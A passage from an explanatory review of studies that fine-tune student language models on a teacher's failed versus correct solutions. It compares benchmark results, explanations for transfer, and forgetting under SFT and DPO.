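| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
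| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

In mathematics, the two kinds of solution worked about equally well for most students. On the broad tests, training on failures was better for all five students, by 12 points on average. It was also better by about 4 points on tests of planning and medical knowledge.

However, many of these failed solutions may have been correct. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the error in each one, and it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics failures (71%) to a wrong reference answer or a mistake in reading the student's answer. If those labels are right, most of the solutions marked wrong were correct, and the experiment mainly compared two sets of correct solutions.

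A second experiment used questions from MMLU's training data, where Gemini attributed only 23% of the failures to errors in the checking. Training on failures again helped outside the training field, but the gain in mathematics was only 2.0 points, and three of the five students clearly gained. For the 7B student, 2.5 points of its 3.6-point gain came from solving four more problems on a 40-problem test. The benefit was much smaller in this experiment, where more of the failures were real, but the subject matter was also different.

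Tian and colleagues attribute their results to the variety among failed solutions. Passing solutions tend to resemble one another, so a student fits them quickly and may learn shortcuts, while failures contain many patterns and take longer to fit. Students trained on failures were also less certain about the next token, which could lead them to try more ways to solve a problem.

The scores during training give this some support. The 7B student trained on passing solutions scored 61.0 on MMLU after both five and 20 epochs, while the one trained on failing solutions rose from 62.6 to 73.1 over the same period.

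### What later tests found

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a similar comparison using solutions from Qwen3-4B and three passes through the data. In mathematics, students trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, the average difference for four students ranged from 0.9 points worse to 1.6 points better with wrong solutions.

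Wrong solutions were again nearly as useful as right ones, but their large advantage on other tasks had gone. Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies, so its MMLU-Pro scores allow a rough comparison:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Tian and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 38.2 |
| SFT on passing solutions | 32.7 | 50.6 |
| SFT on failing solutions | 53.7 | 48.7 |

The two students trained on failures differ by only five points, while those trained on passes differ by 18. The student trained on passing solutions in the first study scored unusually low. Long training on similar solutions could have caused this, perhaps by changing how the student presented its answers. Even the untrained model's score varied by more than 11 points between the two test procedures.

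Di and colleagues tested Tian and colleagues' method as a baseline on students that had already gone through reinforcement learning. It lowered the average score over seven benchmarks for all three students, by 1.8, 0.3 and 1.3 points. On the two out-of-domain tests, ARC scores rose for two students and fell for one, while GPQA scores rose for one, fell for one and stayed the same for one. Tian and colleagues had started from students without this earlier training, so the baseline does not directly replicate their experiment.

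### How imitating a failure can help

A solution with a wrong answer can still be mostly sound. In one problem from Tian and colleagues' data, a graph shows the distance a car has travelled between 6 a.m. and 11 a.m. The model takes each unit on the vertical axis to be 40 miles instead of 20. It then correctly reads off the final height, multiplies, divides by five hours and answers 64 miles per hour, twice the true speed. A student trained to imitate this solution is trained on one misreading and several good steps.

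Hou and colleagues had two language models grade 10,000 wrong solutions from each of their datasets. The models rated the steps in 91% and 82% of them as correct or mostly correct. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 of the roughly 98,000 wrong solutions in their training data with new correct ones, the student's average on general tasks fell from 43.7 to 43.4. The swap changed only a small part of the data, but the result suggests that the wrong solutions did little harm.

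Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also propose, in *Shape of Thought*, that solutions written by another language model are easier for the student to learn from than solutions written by people, because they are more like what the student would write. Rewriting human solutions with a language model also improved results, as expected under this explanation.

Correctness still mattered on one task, Countdown, in which a model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Three student models with almost no initial ability at the task solved 16% to 21% of the problems after training on wrong solutions and 34% to 38% after training on correct ones.

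Students do not seem to memorize the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues retested a 4-billion-parameter student on the problems for which it had imitated wrong solutions. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% of a student trained on right solutions.

Learning to avoid mistakes can't explain the gains from SFT, because SFT makes the failed solutions more likely and nothing in the data marks them as wrong. The student must be learning from what failed and correct solutions have in common, such as sound steps and the habit of working through a problem. DPO largely cancels the training signal from what the two responses share, so its gains need a different explanation, which may include learning to avoid mistakes.

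The evidence comes mostly from the failures of capable models. Qwen3-8B has fewer parameters than two of Tian and colleagues' students, but imitating its solutions raised the 32B student's average mathematics score from 39.7 to over 70. A much weaker model's failures probably contain fewer sound steps and so would be worse to imitate.

Reinforcing wrong answers can also reduce transfer. A common reinforcement learning method scores each answer against the average for a group of the student's own answers, so a wrong answer can earn a positive score if the rest of the group is worse. *CoRPO* (2025) changes the method to prevent this. After training on code, the model trained with CoRPO scored 90.1% on mathematics, compared with 88.8% for the usual method, but did slightly worse on code. The difference in mathematics is small, and this training was on-policy.

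### Losses on unrelated tasks

Preference training seems to cause less forgetting than SFT, but it does cause some. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what models lost after training on legal data. Instruction fine-tuning, a form of SFT, reduced general knowledge by 4.3% for Llama models and 11.3% for Gemma models, mainly in mathematics and code, while DPO largely preserved it. Performance across languages fell more, by about 9% under DPO and by up to 29.4% under instruction fine-tuning, a loss that a developer would miss by testing only in English.

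Mixing in general data may limit forgetting. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used preference pairs to update a model's factual knowledge and found almost no change on six general benchmarks during the preference stage. Half of the training data were general preference pairs, which probably helped, though the study did not measure how much.

When trained for too long, the same model developed a different fault: it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. This happened in 2.8% of its answers at the best checkpoint and 14% by the end of training, and these answers were less accurate than the rest. The preference pairs in this study concerned facts, but Wang, Lu and colleagues' student, which was trained on checked failures, also began to write much longer answers. Answer length and repetition are easy to measure at each checkpoint, even on tasks without a checker.
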